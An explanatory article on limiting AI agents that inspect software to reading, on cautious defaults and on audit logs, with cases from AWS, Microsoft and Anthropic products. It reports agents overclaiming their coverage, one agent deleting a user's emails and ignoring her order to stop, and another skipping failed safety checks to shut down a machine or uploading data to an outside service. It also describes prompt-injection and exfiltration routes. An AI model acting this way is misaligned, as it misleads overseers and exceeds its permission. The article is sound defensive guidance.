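# Human review and audit logs for AI agents that inspect software without changing it

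## What an inspecting agent does and how it can go wrong

An inspecting agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to examine a software system and report on it, and whose task does not include changing that system. Software teams use these agents to audit code for defects, find out why a service has failed, and explain programs that nobody on the team knows well. People act on the agent's written report by patching the code, changing a setting, or deciding that nothing needs doing. Most of the harm an inspecting agent can cause results from those decisions, so a guarantee that the agent cannot alter anything prevents less harm than it seems to.

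### The loop

The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model only produces text. The harness is an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests and applies the permission rules. Each request to do something, such as read a file, search the code or query a log, is a tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

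Every action passes through the harness, so the harness can control what the agent does. It can refuse a call, or pause and show a person an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny the call. An approval prompt is one kind of review gate, a point where work stops until a person or an automated reviewer (a separate model) approves it. The harness can also keep an action log, which records each call with its result and any approval. The log is useful because the model does not write it.

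A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. By the time the agent writes its report, it may therefore have only a condensed version of a file it opened on its tenth call.

### Three common jobs

In a code audit, the agent reads source code and lists what is wrong with it. Each claim it reports about the system, whether about a defect or a cause of failure, is a finding. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four read-only agents to audit a repository whose documentation advertised 25 "cognitive" modules. The agents answered the same four questions about every module and cited line numbers for each verdict. The paper reports that 18 of the modules computed a value that never reached any output. It did not measure how reliable the agents were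 as auditors. Experiments on 11 of the modules overturned no verdicts, but the other 14 verdicts rest on the agents' reading alone.

Outage diagnosis starts from a symptom and relies mostly on logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path between services). Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes an assistant that compared query volumes, delays and recent code releases during a database outage and correctly identified one web endpoint as the likely cause.

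The agent's remaining job is to explain code. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) points out that developers ask questions about unfamiliar code before they extend, debug or maintain it. For *RepoProbe* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues collected 500 such questions from public developer forums and put them to 20 models, all from early 2026 or before. The top scorer earned 84.7% of the marks for clarity and 60.3% for technical content. Some models also proposed code changes when the question called only for an explanation, which Yang and colleagues call edit bias.

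### A running example

The running example is an invented case. A company asks an agent to audit its billing service, which has 200 files. The agent makes 600 tool calls and delivers a report with 40 findings, in which it also writes, "I reviewed every file."

The team learns rather little from this report. Six hundred calls on 200 files average three per file, but the agent could have made three calls on every file or all 600 on the 50 files with promising names. The team can use the action log to check whether the claim about every file is true, but not whether the 40 findings are correct.

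### Five kinds of harm

A false finding is a claim in the agent's report that is not true of the system. Its consequences depend on how people use it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a false alarm, an unsafe patch and an incorrect account of an incident as consequences.

*AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it*, from AWS for the Real World, describes a wrong diagnosis by AWS DevOps Agent, the diagnostic agent that Amazon's cloud division sells. The testers gave the agent a small inventory program that failed on every run with an access-denied error. The program's TABLE_NAME setting pointed to a database table called devops-agent-inventory-v1, but its access policy permitted updates to devops-agent-inventory, without the suffix. The agent found both facts and the exact configuration change behind them. It then blamed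 the policy and recommended pointing it at the -v1 table, which does not exist. The mistake was actually in the setting, so following the advice would have broken a correct policy and left the program failing with a different error.

This error is hard for a reviewer to catch because all the evidence in the report was accurate. Someone who spot-checked the quoted setting and policy would have found both as described. In another test, the agent correctly diagnosed a missing permission, so a team could easily have already trusted its diagnoses when they reviewed the inventory case.

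*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable mistakes in tests of ten combinations of model and agent software on 500 faults in a test system. The best combination named the right service in 90% of cases. In 86% of its 50 failures, the agent misread measurements in a way that can reverse the direction of the fault between the service making a request and the service answering it. In 42%, it trusted the strongest signal too much, and so could blame a service affected by the fault instead of the source, which showed weaker signals. A single failure could involve both mistakes. Even the correct answers rested on incomplete reconstructions of how the fault had spread.

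False findings are often partly right. Descriptions of outages tend to have the form "A due to B", and according to *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models tend to repeat A, which is usually already in the incident summary, and fail to identify B. The agent's loop can then compound an early mistake, because the mistake stays in the prompt and affects each later step. An engineer at the company Arthur describes a debugging session in which an agent got nearly every step right but made one small error early on, and so spent most of two hours on a database catastrophe that was not going to happen.

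Adding more agents does not always prevent false findings. In one case from *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, some explicitly told to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. False findings also take time to review, even when nobody believes them. The same paper reports that the open-source project curl permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, so its maintainers were reading more than twenty reports for each real bug.

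A missed defect is a flaw that the agent's report does not identify. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, assembled 265 real code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each with a known vulnerability. The agents received the change and the surrounding code, and a finding counted only if it explained the root cause. Eight recent models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and 23 were not caught by any model. Results also depended on the harness. One model's share fell by 8.3 percentage points in a security-focused harness, while another's, on the tasks it completed, rose by 7.7 points in a different harness.

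In 68% of the misses, the agent filed a finding on a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. Such a finding can waste effort and leave the real flaw in place, because whoever investigates it may close the matter after establishing that the described problem isn't there. The test was also easier than a full audit because the code change nearly always led the agents to the right file, whereas an agent auditing the billing service has to pick that file out of 200.

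When an agent misses a defect, nothing in its report shows the omission. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over from human reviewers, concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure about a change will typically say so, whereas a model may silently approve it.

An overclaim is a statement in the report that the agent did work which the action log shows it did not do. "I reviewed every file" is an overclaim if the contents of even one of the 200 files never reached the model. Overclaims are common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents left files unread in 67.9% of review runs and gave a misleading picture of their coverage in 80.4% of those runs. Overclaims compound the problem of the missed defects, because a team that believes the agent read every file has no reason to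 open the unread ones itself.

An agent can disclose secrets or personal data without making an error. The billing service's configuration may hold a database password, and its logs may hold customers' names and addresses. When the agent reads them, the harness includes them in the next prompt it sends to the model's server. Unless the company runs the model itself, the data has then left the company. It may also appear in the report, in a ticket, and in the action log. AWS states in its security documentation that DevOps Agent does not filter personal information out of its summaries, and advises customers to redact such data before it enters their logs.

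The last kind of harm is an unintended effect of a read. The HTTP standard calls a request "safe" if the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. But the standard also allows a server to attach side effects to a safe request; thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes the passage from a version that has since been replaced. For example, opening a link in the billing service might mark an invoice as received.

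An inspecting agent could also cause an outage through load alone. The outage in Grafana Labs' account began with a "harmless" query in AI-generated code, which grew without limit and used up the database's connections. At the software company Honeycomb, a failing cache sent a surge of reads to a production database, and a few ordinary writes then appear to have triggered a deadlock. An inspecting agent caused neither outage, but one that writes its own queries against a live database could produce either kind of load.

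Attackers can use prompt injection to cause several of these harms deliberately. Prompt injection occurs when the inspected material contains text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. AWS describes an attacker who plants such text in data that the system will later process, and lists logs and resource tags among the data its agent takes in. In source code, the text could be in a comment, a variable name or a quotation, and *The End of Code Review* warns that it could direct an agent to overlook a vulnerability. An inspecting agent cannot easily avoid this risk, because its job is to read material that other people wrote.

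### Which measure answers which harm

Four measures are in common use, with review gates at set points between them. With read-only access, the system blocks any change the agent attempts. Cautious defaults keep the agent from using files, networks and expensive operations until somebody allows it. Labels show readers that a machine wrote the report and whether a person has checked it. The action log records what the agent did, so that reviewers can compare the report with the work.

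| Harm | Effect of read-only access | Measures that address it |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | None | Review gate before anyone acts on the finding; label for unconfirmed findings |
| Missed defect | None | Action log, for files the agent never read; independent review for the rest |
| Overclaim | None | Comparison of the report with the action log |
| Disclosure of secrets or personal data | Slight: the agent can still read the data | Defaults that put sensitive files and outside networks off limits; review gate before the report leaves the team |
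| Unintended effect of a read | Partial: it blocks writes but not load or hidden side effects | Defaults that cap time and volume; approval prompts for risky calls; action log for tracing the cause |

Read-only access does not prevent false findings, missed defects or overclaims. DevOps Agent could have misdiagnosed the inventory program even under the strictest permissions, because the mistake was in its reasoning and a person would have carried out the fix. Read-only access is the easiest of the measures to verify, and a team that has verified it may wrongly regard the whole arrangement as safe.

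The people at the review gates have to catch false findings, and that is a weak point. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, and that long use of such systems erodes the skills a reviewer needs. In the billing case, a reviewer has to judge 40 findings, any of which may combine accurate quotations from the code with a wrong conclusion. Missed defects are even harder to catch. If the agent opened the file but overlooked the defect, the log shows only that the file was read and the report has no entry to check, so only a second examination of the code can reveal the defect.

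## Limiting the agent to reading

Teams use five mechanisms, often several at once, to keep an agent from making changes. From weakest to strongest, they are an instruction to the model, a restricted list of tools, a filter on shell commands, an operating-system sandbox, and limits on the credentials the agent holds. Credentials without write permission prevent changes even if the model ignores its instructions.

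### Five ways to enforce it

In the billing audit, the agent's standing instructions might include the line "Do not modify files or records." Models usually follow such instructions, so the line prevents many accidental edits, but nothing else enforces it. If the model doesn't comply, the write goes through like any other, and the team learns of it from the action log or from the damage. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *Safe AWS operations with AI*, a guide from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, treats such instructions as a way to reduce mistakes, not as a defence.

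With a restricted tool list, the harness rather than the agent determines which actions are possible. If the harness has no tool for editing files, a request to edit one only produces an error. The restriction fails when a tool can do more than the team assumed. For example, a general-purpose shell tool can do nearly anything that the account running it can do.

Configuration mistakes can also undo a tool list. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the documentation for its Claude agent-building kit, warns about a setting called allowed_tools. The setting approves the listed tools in advance and leaves every other tool available, subject to the permission mode in force, though its name suggests that the agent can use only the listed tools. In the mode called bypassPermissions, the harness approves the other tools as well, so an agent whose list contains only the Read tool can still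 write files and run shell commands, and no error appears at any point. Any helper agents it starts inherit that mode, and the developer cannot override it for an individual helper.

Anthropic advises developers to combine the list of approved tools with a mode called dontAsk, which denies every tool not approved in advance. A rule that denies a particular tool by name offers stronger protection because it applies in every mode, including bypassPermissions.

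The same kit has a plan mode for work that should not change the code. In this mode, the harness runs only read-only tools and read-only shell commands, and Claude studies the code without editing source files. Anthropic suggests it for code review. However, the program that runs the agent can switch modes mid-session with immediate effect, so a session that began in plan mode may not have ended in it.

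Plan mode allows some shell commands because an agent inspecting software is slow without them. One command can search the history of 200 files, which would otherwise take a great many separate reads. With a command filter, the harness checks each command and runs only those classified as read-only. This classification has to predict what a command will do from its text, and such filters have failed in released coding agents. A failure is hard to spot because the log shows an approved command, and the change may not be discovered until much later.

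With a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits and doesn't need to interpret the agent's commands. If the sandbox makes the billing repository read-only, every program the agent starts gets an error when it tries to write there. Yan notes that OpenAI's Codex combines such a sandbox with approval modes and fixed rules. Sandboxes give less control over remote systems. A sandbox can block or permit a connection to the billing database, but once it permits the connection, it cannot distinguish a query from a deletion. AWS uses a proxy to deal with this. According to AWS's *What's new* page, since July 2026 DevOps Agent has run each investigation's code in its own small virtual machine and sent calls to AWS services through a proxy that permits only read operations.

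When credentials limit an agent to reading, the inspected system enforces the limit. The billing database checks every request against the permissions of the account that sent it, so an account with only read permission cannot insert a row even if the model, the harness and the sandbox have all failed. The error message normally includes the missing permission. When this control fails, it is usually because the account has more permissions than the agent needs. For example, an agent that a developer starts on a laptop may run with the developer's own login. Excess permissions cause no errors, so nobody notices them until the agent uses one.

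Instructions and tool limits are weaker than restricted credentials, but they are still useful. An instruction not to write keeps the agent from wasting calls on operations that will fail, and a short tool list makes its behaviour easier to follow in the log. The credentials should still be restrictive enough that the team would accept the consequences if every other control failed.

### Why a tool's description is a poor guide

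A team that limits an agent to read-only tools has to know which tools only read. This is easy with a handful of built-in tools, but agents increasingly get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside services offer tools that an agent can discover while running. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. Its supplier can also add an optional annotation, readOnlyHint, to declare that the tool changes nothing, but the annotation does not prevent the tool from writing. Yan points out that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe what the tools do.

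Yan also measured how accurately a language model can sort tools when nobody is trying to deceive it. The collection had 538 tools from 36 MCP servers. Three people independently labelled 120 of them by what each could do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send or spend, and a tool could have several labels. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input specifications. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's full set of labels matched the people's for 69.0% of the test tools, and its main label matched for 90.0%.

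For read-only access, the 69.0% score matters more than the 90.0% score, which doesn't count missing secondary labels as errors. Suppose a tool mainly searches customer records but also saves each search. A model that labelled it only "read" would be correct under the 90.0% score, and a team relying on that label would give its inspecting agent a tool that writes. The 69.0% score is somewhat too strict, because it also counts superfluous labels as errors, and those only lead to unnecessary blocks.

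Simpler methods did worse. Yan compared four on all 120 tools, including the 20 used for refinement:

| Method | All labels match | Main label matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the full description | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Searching names and descriptions for action words | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Assigning each tool a broad read, write or admin level | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similarly worded tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

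The broad levels "read, write or admin", which many services use to divide their permissions, did worst on the full set of labels. Each level combines actions that a team may want to treat differently.

Yan then simulated a rule blocking each category of action in turn. Using the language model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. At that 14% miss rate, if the billing audit team connected a set of MCP servers that included ten tools able to write, an average of 1.4 of those tools would get past the block. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one got past would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. The risk with everyday tools is probably lower, because Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes ones.

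Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person helped only a little. It cut the share passing without review from 14% to 11% and raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The model was seldom uncertain, with only 3 of the 120 tools falling below the confidence threshold. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels in different runs, so the same tool could be blocked in one run and permitted in another. Ten clear-cut tools received the same labels every time.

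Even perfect agreement between the model and the reference labels would not have shown that the labels were correct. The people who wrote the reference labels used the same descriptions as the model and did not run the tools, so both would have missed anything a tool did that its description left out. The test also excluded deliberately misleading descriptions. Some tools don't fit a single label, because a tool that passes any statement to a database reads or writes depending on the statement. A team can use labels like these to draft its tool list, but it should give the agent read-only credentials so that writes are blocked even when a tool is mislabeled.

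### AWS DevOps Agent as a worked case

DevOps Agent, which AWS now calls AWS Ops Agent, combines several of these mechanisms. Its limits also changed a good deal during 2026.

The customer controls the agent's role, a set of permissions that the agent takes on in each AWS account it inspects. AWS advises customers to grant roles only read permissions. Its sample policies name individual actions, such as fetching log entries or listing servers, and can narrow them further by region, tag, or resource name (for instance, only functions whose names begin with "production-"). AWS also cautions against restricting access too much, because the agent may not find the cause of an outage if it lies in a network component or database the agent can't inspect.

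AWS controls a second limit inside the product, which blocks some operations even when the role allows them. *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (Takayama, 2026), a post on Classmethod's engineering blog, reports a test in which the role held AdministratorAccess, AWS's broadest ready-made set of permissions. Takayama asked the agent to count the entries in an activity log using Athena, a query service. Athena scanned about 6.25 GB in 68.5 seconds and then failed, because it stores its results in a file and the agent could not write to the storage location. The internal limit held, but even counting rows required a write, which makes "read-only" harder to define than it sounds. A team has to either permit one narrow write or do without such queries.

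Both limits can change without any decision by the customer. AWS published nine versions of its ready-made investigation policy between March 26 and July 2, 2026, and Takayama found that the later ones added permissions and removed none. AWS automatically applies the current version to every role that uses the policy. On August 5, AWS widened the internal limit to cover every action in its general ReadOnlyAccess policy, as well as starting Athena queries and decrypting data. Customers still had to add these permissions to the role, but an agent whose role already had administrator rights, like the one in Takayama's test, would presumably have gained the new abilities immediately. These changes are a good reason to treat the role's policies as the only real limit, as AWS does, and to write those policies out instead of adopting the ready-made one.

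AWS explained that, in the original design, the agent's tools could not change resources except to open tickets and support cases. Neither alters the customer's infrastructure, but both send text to new readers. Since the agent does not filter personal data from its summaries, a customer's address in a log entry could end up in a ticket or support case. Tools that customers connect through MCP are another exception, and AWS makes the customer responsible for ensuring that they are read-only.

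On August 25, 2026, AWS added "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default. To enable them in an AWS account, the customer registers a separate role and turns on a setting. AWS's ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits every action outside nine services that deal with identity, accounts and credentials, as well as eight actions within those services.

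The agent never has all of these permissions at once. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, quotes AWS's explanation that the role sets the maximum permissions the agent can receive. An operator must approve each write, and the agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. In Takayama's test, the agent could not add a missing firewall rule because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported operations, although the role permitted it. The agent did repair a network route after Takayama approved the change. AWS blocks some operations even after approval, including deleting resources and changing the boundaries on the agent's own permissions.

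According to its *Document history*, AWS extended the agent to outside services, including the code hosts GitHub and GitLab, on November 20 and added pages on December 2 about plans that the agent carries out one stage at a time. A security assessment from July would therefore describe a product that could not change infrastructure, but by December that was no longer true for every customer.

A team that wants the agent only to inspect should leave the action role unregistered. The setting has no effect in an AWS account without that role, so turning it on by accident would not let the agent change the account. The agent reaches code hosts and ticket systems through connections with their own permissions, so the team has to restrict those separately. Since September, AWS has let customers create a private GitHub connection and choose read-only access for it.

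### What reading still permits

Read-only credentials leave several risks in place, one of which is that the agent may find other credentials that let it write. If the billing service's configuration contains its database password, an agent that can read the file, run a shell and reach the database could log in as the billing service and change data. The best protection is to remove passwords and keys from the material before the agent starts. By July 2026, customers could let DevOps Agent decrypt stored files and read the parameters that applications use, both of which Takayama lists as optional permissions. A team should check what those parameters contain before granting either permission.

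AWS stores an investigation's data in the region the customer chooses but may process the model's input and output elsewhere, which the team may not expect. For customers in the European Union, processing stays within the Union. For those in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo, it can take place in any region worldwide, even if the customer's own policies restrict data to certain regions.

Prompt injection can do less damage through a read-only agent, because the injected text cannot cause a write that the credentials forbid. It can still influence what the agent reads and reports. AWS runs classifiers meant to detect injected instructions and tells customers to connect only trusted data sources. That advice is hard to follow for a billing service, whose logs may include text typed by its users. The problem may also last longer now that DevOps Agent keeps notes on past investigations, since those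 notes could include text that misled it.

Every request to an outside service also sends data out. An agent that looks up an error message in a search engine sends that message to the search company, including any customer's email address in it. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction to put a secret into a web address and fetch it. The agent only reads a page, but the secret ends up in the site operator's records. Limiting which addresses the agent can contact helps prevent this, while limiting its ability to write does not. DevOps Agent's sandbox has a list of permitted outside addresses. AWS notes that the sandbox automatically permits the host of whichever software-package registry the customer selects, so the list can include addresses the customer didn't enter.

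Reading also consumes resources, as the outages at Grafana Labs and Honeycomb showed. Takayama's request to count log entries looked trivial but scanned 6.25 GB. The agent's time also costs money. DevOps Agent charged $0.0083 per second, or about $30 an hour, with no cap on total cost when AWS for the Real World tested it. At that rate, a task that ran unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend would cost about $1,800. Permissions control what the agent can read but not how many reads it makes, so caps on time and volume belong in the agent's defaults.

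### Access for the billing audit

The table shows one reasonable arrangement for the invented billing service, assuming the company runs the agent itself and gives it a shell inside a sandbox.

| Material | What the agent receives | What enforces the limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code (200 files) | A copy of one fixed version, which the agent cannot write to | Sandbox | Injected instructions in comments |
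| Configuration | Settings, with passwords and keys removed beforehand | The script that prepares the copy | A secret in a file the script does not cover |
| Application logs | An export of the last 30 days, with customers' details removed | The script that prepares the export | Details in an unexpected format; text written by customers |
| Billing database | Table structure and row counts, from a replica | Permissions of a dedicated database account | Heavy queries on the replica |
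| Billing service's web pages | Nothing | Sandbox network rules | None from this route |
| Ticket system | Nothing; a person files the findings | The agent has no credentials for it | None from this route |
| Other networks | Nothing; only the harness contacts the model provider | Sandbox network rules | The provider still receives everything the agent reads |

Working from a copy protects the original repository, and fixing the version lets a reviewer later see exactly the code the agent saw. The replica is a second database that copies changes from the main one, so a slow query there should not delay customers' payments. The agent has no access to the service's web pages because opening an invoice link there might change a record.

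An agent that cannot read the database rows cannot find defects that are visible only in the data, such as invoices charged twice. If the team suspects such a defect, it can let the agent read one more table for one audit, preferably with customers' details masked, and then withdraw the permission.

### Testing that writes fail

Before the audit begins, somebody should check that the limits work. For the billing database, the tester first creates a table called audit_probe with three rows, which no other program uses. Losing or changing these rows would harm nobody, so the test is safe even if the limit turns out to be missing. The test then has five steps:

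1. Record the number of rows and their contents.
2. Log in with the agent's own database account, from an ordinary script, and read the three rows. This confirms that the account and the connection work.
3. With the same account, try to insert a fourth row. The database should refuse and cite a missing permission.
4. Count the rows again from an administrator's account. There should still be three, with the same contents.
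5. Insert the same row from an account that is allowed to write, confirm that it appears, and delete it. This shows that the attempt in step 3 was a valid one.

The last step is easy to leave out, but without a successful insert for comparison, the tester could mistake a failure caused by a misspelled table name or a dropped connection for a working limit. The replica probably rejects all writes regardless of the account, so the tester should also attempt the insert on the main database, where the account may exist too.

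The script matters because it bypasses the model and the harness. If the tester asked the agent to insert a row and the agent declined, the tester would learn something about the agent's instructions but not whether the database blocks writes. In Takayama's failed Athena query, the system refused a write even though the role had administrator rights, so a tester who saw only the refusal could have wrongly concluded that the role was read-only. DevOps Agent's role is set up for AWS's own service to use, so an ordinary script cannot simply assume it. The customer should therefore read the role's policies as well as attempt a write through the agent.

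One refused insert also doesn't show that the database would refuse other operations, so the tester should have the database list every permission the account holds. The tester should run a similar test on each of the other limits, for example by trying to create an empty file in the repository copy from inside the sandbox and trying to open a connection to an outside address that the company controls.

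The team can also test whether the agent's reads have side effects. It sets up a test copy of the billing service with no other traffic, records its state, lets the agent carry out a normal audit, and records the state again. Apart from changes the service makes on its own schedule, any difference came from the agent's reads. The team should repeat all these tests whenever it changes the credentials or tools, and on a schedule if a vendor controls any of the limits. AWS, for example, issued nine versions of its investigation policy in 14 weeks, and a single test at installation would have been out of date within a month.

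## Setting cautious defaults

A default determines what the harness does when no one has made a decision. Permissions cover the cases a team foresaw, but an inspecting agent soon meets others, such as a tool that no rule mentions or an approval request made when no reviewer is awake. A team that never checked the default settings has in effect accepted the vendor's choices for these cases.

### The decisions to settle beforehand

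| Undecided matter | Cautious setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A tool on no list | Refuse it | Some work waits until a person has examined the tool and listed it |
| A command the harness cannot classify | Treat it as a write | Harmless commands fail or cause prompts |
| A request that nobody answers | Refuse it, record it and let the agent continue | Gaps in the inspection |
| A new data source | Keep it closed until a person opens it | The agent may miss a fault that lies there |
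| The lifetime of a permission | End it with the task | The same requests come back in the next task |
| What a subagent inherits | All the parent's restrictions, and only the tools it needs | More configuration, and some subagents fail |
| The length of a run | Cap the time and the volume of reads | The run may end with files unread |

Vendors set different defaults for tools that no rule covers. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud, runs such a tool unless somebody has marked it as needing approval. Anthropic's *Permission policies* gives two defaults for the agents that Anthropic hosts. Tools from MCP servers need approval, so that a tool added to a server later cannot run unnoticed. Built-in tools, including a shell, do not, so an inspecting agent left on the default settings can run shell commands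 without human approval.

Microsoft found that an MCP server could silently expand what it offered after a customer connected it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. A team should therefore list individual tools instead of whole servers, and compare the tools' descriptions and inputs with the approved versions before each audit.

According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a shell command, and always asks when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. Checks that customers add themselves often let the agent proceed when they fail. SRE Agent supports hooks, which are scripts or model prompts that can examine a tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, the call goes ahead if the hook crashes, unless an administrator has changed the failMode setting from "allow" to "block". Augment Code, another maker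 of coding agents, also lets the tool run when such a check crashes or times out. This keeps a broken script from halting every investigation, but the team may not notice that its check has stopped working.

An agent can make the same mistake in its own reasoning. Microsoft describes a run in which SRE Agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier shutdown that had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. Microsoft does not specify whether this was a test or a production run.

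How the harness handles unanswered requests matters most when an agent works overnight. Suppose that on the 40th of its 600 calls, the billing audit's agent requests a log folder outside the agreed material. If the harness waits for an answer, the team finds 39 completed calls in the morning. If it refuses the request and the agent moves on, the team may find 599 completed calls and one known gap. If it treats the lack of an answer as approval, all 600 calls will have run, one of them without permission.

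All three behaviours exist in current products. Anthropic's hosted sessions wait indefinitely. Anthropic documents that in unattended Claude Code runs with no permission mode set, the harness refuses calls that need approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve them. OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes* describes the permissive choice, in which local sessions start with approvals off and full access to the machine so that unattended work can continue. Waiting can also take longer than a team expects. Under Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an ordinary SRE Agent user can request an action but only an administrator can approve it, so the engineer on call may be unable to approve it.

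The first time Claude Code's file tools try to read outside the working folder, it prompts the user, who can block all such reads from then on. In unattended and background runs, it skips this prompt and allows the read. An overnight audit therefore needs the block set beforehand.

New destinations for data need the same care. When SRE Agent had no tool for interpreting a screenshot, it found a free text-recognition service online and uploaded the image. The image was only a test, but Microsoft recognised that customer data could have left the same way and now blocks outside connections by default. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

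Permissions often last longer than the person granting them intended. If a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", the harness saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository. Permission to edit files ends with the session, according to Anthropic. The shell permission therefore lasts longer, even though a shell command can edit files and do much else. Microsoft's SRE Agent team made each credential expire after one tool call.

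Restrictions stated in conversation can also be lost. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the automated reviewer in Claude Code treats that as a reason to block a push, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. A written deny rule stays in force when this happens.

A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. In Claude Code, it inherits the parent's tools and permission mode unless its definition specifies others. However, Anthropic notes that if the parent is in auto mode, accepts edits automatically, or uses bypassPermissions, its mode overrides the one in the subagent's definition. The subagent's tool list still applies, so a team that wants a read-only subagent should restrict that list. If a background subagent asks for approval and the user grants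 it for the rest of the session, the main agent gets that permission too.

SRE Agent's subagents inherit the parent's run mode but not the hooks attached to the parent. A hook on the parent can check the launch of a subagent but none of the subagent's later calls. Deep Agents Code, a coding agent from LangChain, has a similar gap because its automated review of the main agent does not cover what subagents do. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex subagents inherit the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits also apply to their commands.

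Caps on a run can be simple. With a four-hour cap, an unnoticed weekend run of AWS DevOps Agent would have cost about $120 instead of $1,800.

### Reading the whole table: Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes. In Review, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft lists Review as the default for new agents, but that alone doesn't mean a new agent always asks first.

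Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for scheduled tasks and for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of alert. The agent-level setting applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own. An alert at night could therefore lead to a restart that nobody approved, even though Microsoft, on the same page, recommends Review for production incidents.

Review also covers less than its name suggests. The table describes a setup in which the customer has added no hooks or tool rules and no connected service has its own approval setting.

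| Action | In Review | In an incident plan left at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Read an Azure resource | Runs | Runs |
| Restart a service, if the agent's role permits it | Waits for an administrator | Runs |
| Send an email or post to Teams | Runs | Runs |
| Query an external data source | Runs | Runs |
| Delete an Azure resource with an Azure command | Refused | Refused |

Review holds back only service restarts, which an inspecting agent does not need to perform. It does not stop the agent from disclosing a customer's address in an email, a Teams post or an external query.

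The access defaults are more cautious. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a new agent can only read Azure resources until somebody grants it more access, and it refuses all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. An Autonomous plan can therefore change little at first. But if a team grants write permission for work in the chat, where Review applies, its incident plans gain the same permission without the approval step. *Execute Mitigations* also mentions a ReadOnly mode, but *Run Modes* doesn't list it, so a team that wants an agent only to inspect should rely on the read-only role.

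A rule that the agent must ask before using the email tool would not reliably close the email gap. In Autonomous mode, SRE Agent approves such requests automatically. In Review mode, any user can override the rule for one conversation by adding an "allow" rule, which takes priority. A global "deny" rule still blocks the tool in both cases, unless an administrator's hook overrides it. If the audit doesn't need email, denying the tool is simpler than requiring approval.

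Microsoft has also changed the defaults. An earlier version of its documentation listed Review as the default for incident response plans and did not allow a plan to be more autonomous than the agent-level mode. A team working from old notes would expect an approval step that a new plan no longer has. The team can check by requesting the same harmless change, such as adding a tag to a test resource, through the chat, a test alert and a scheduled task, and noting which of the three waits for approval.

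The defaults in other products also need checking. In SecureAuth's *Access Policies*, requests are "denied by default" when there are no rules, but new organisations start with a rule that allows everything. Docker warns that the author of a downloaded agent configuration can make autonomous operation the default for any user who has not chosen a mode.

### How defaults wear away

Users can override even a cautious default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which have almost the same effect because a Python program can delete files or contact any server. If all these percentages refer to active users, only about 1.5% had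 written only narrow rules.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Users bypassed permission checks from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. That figure probably overstates the danger, since Anthropic recommends bypassing checks only in isolated environments such as containers, and some of these sessions presumably ran in them. Both figures also describe coding in general, where users need the agent to change files, so they may not apply to agents that only inspect software.

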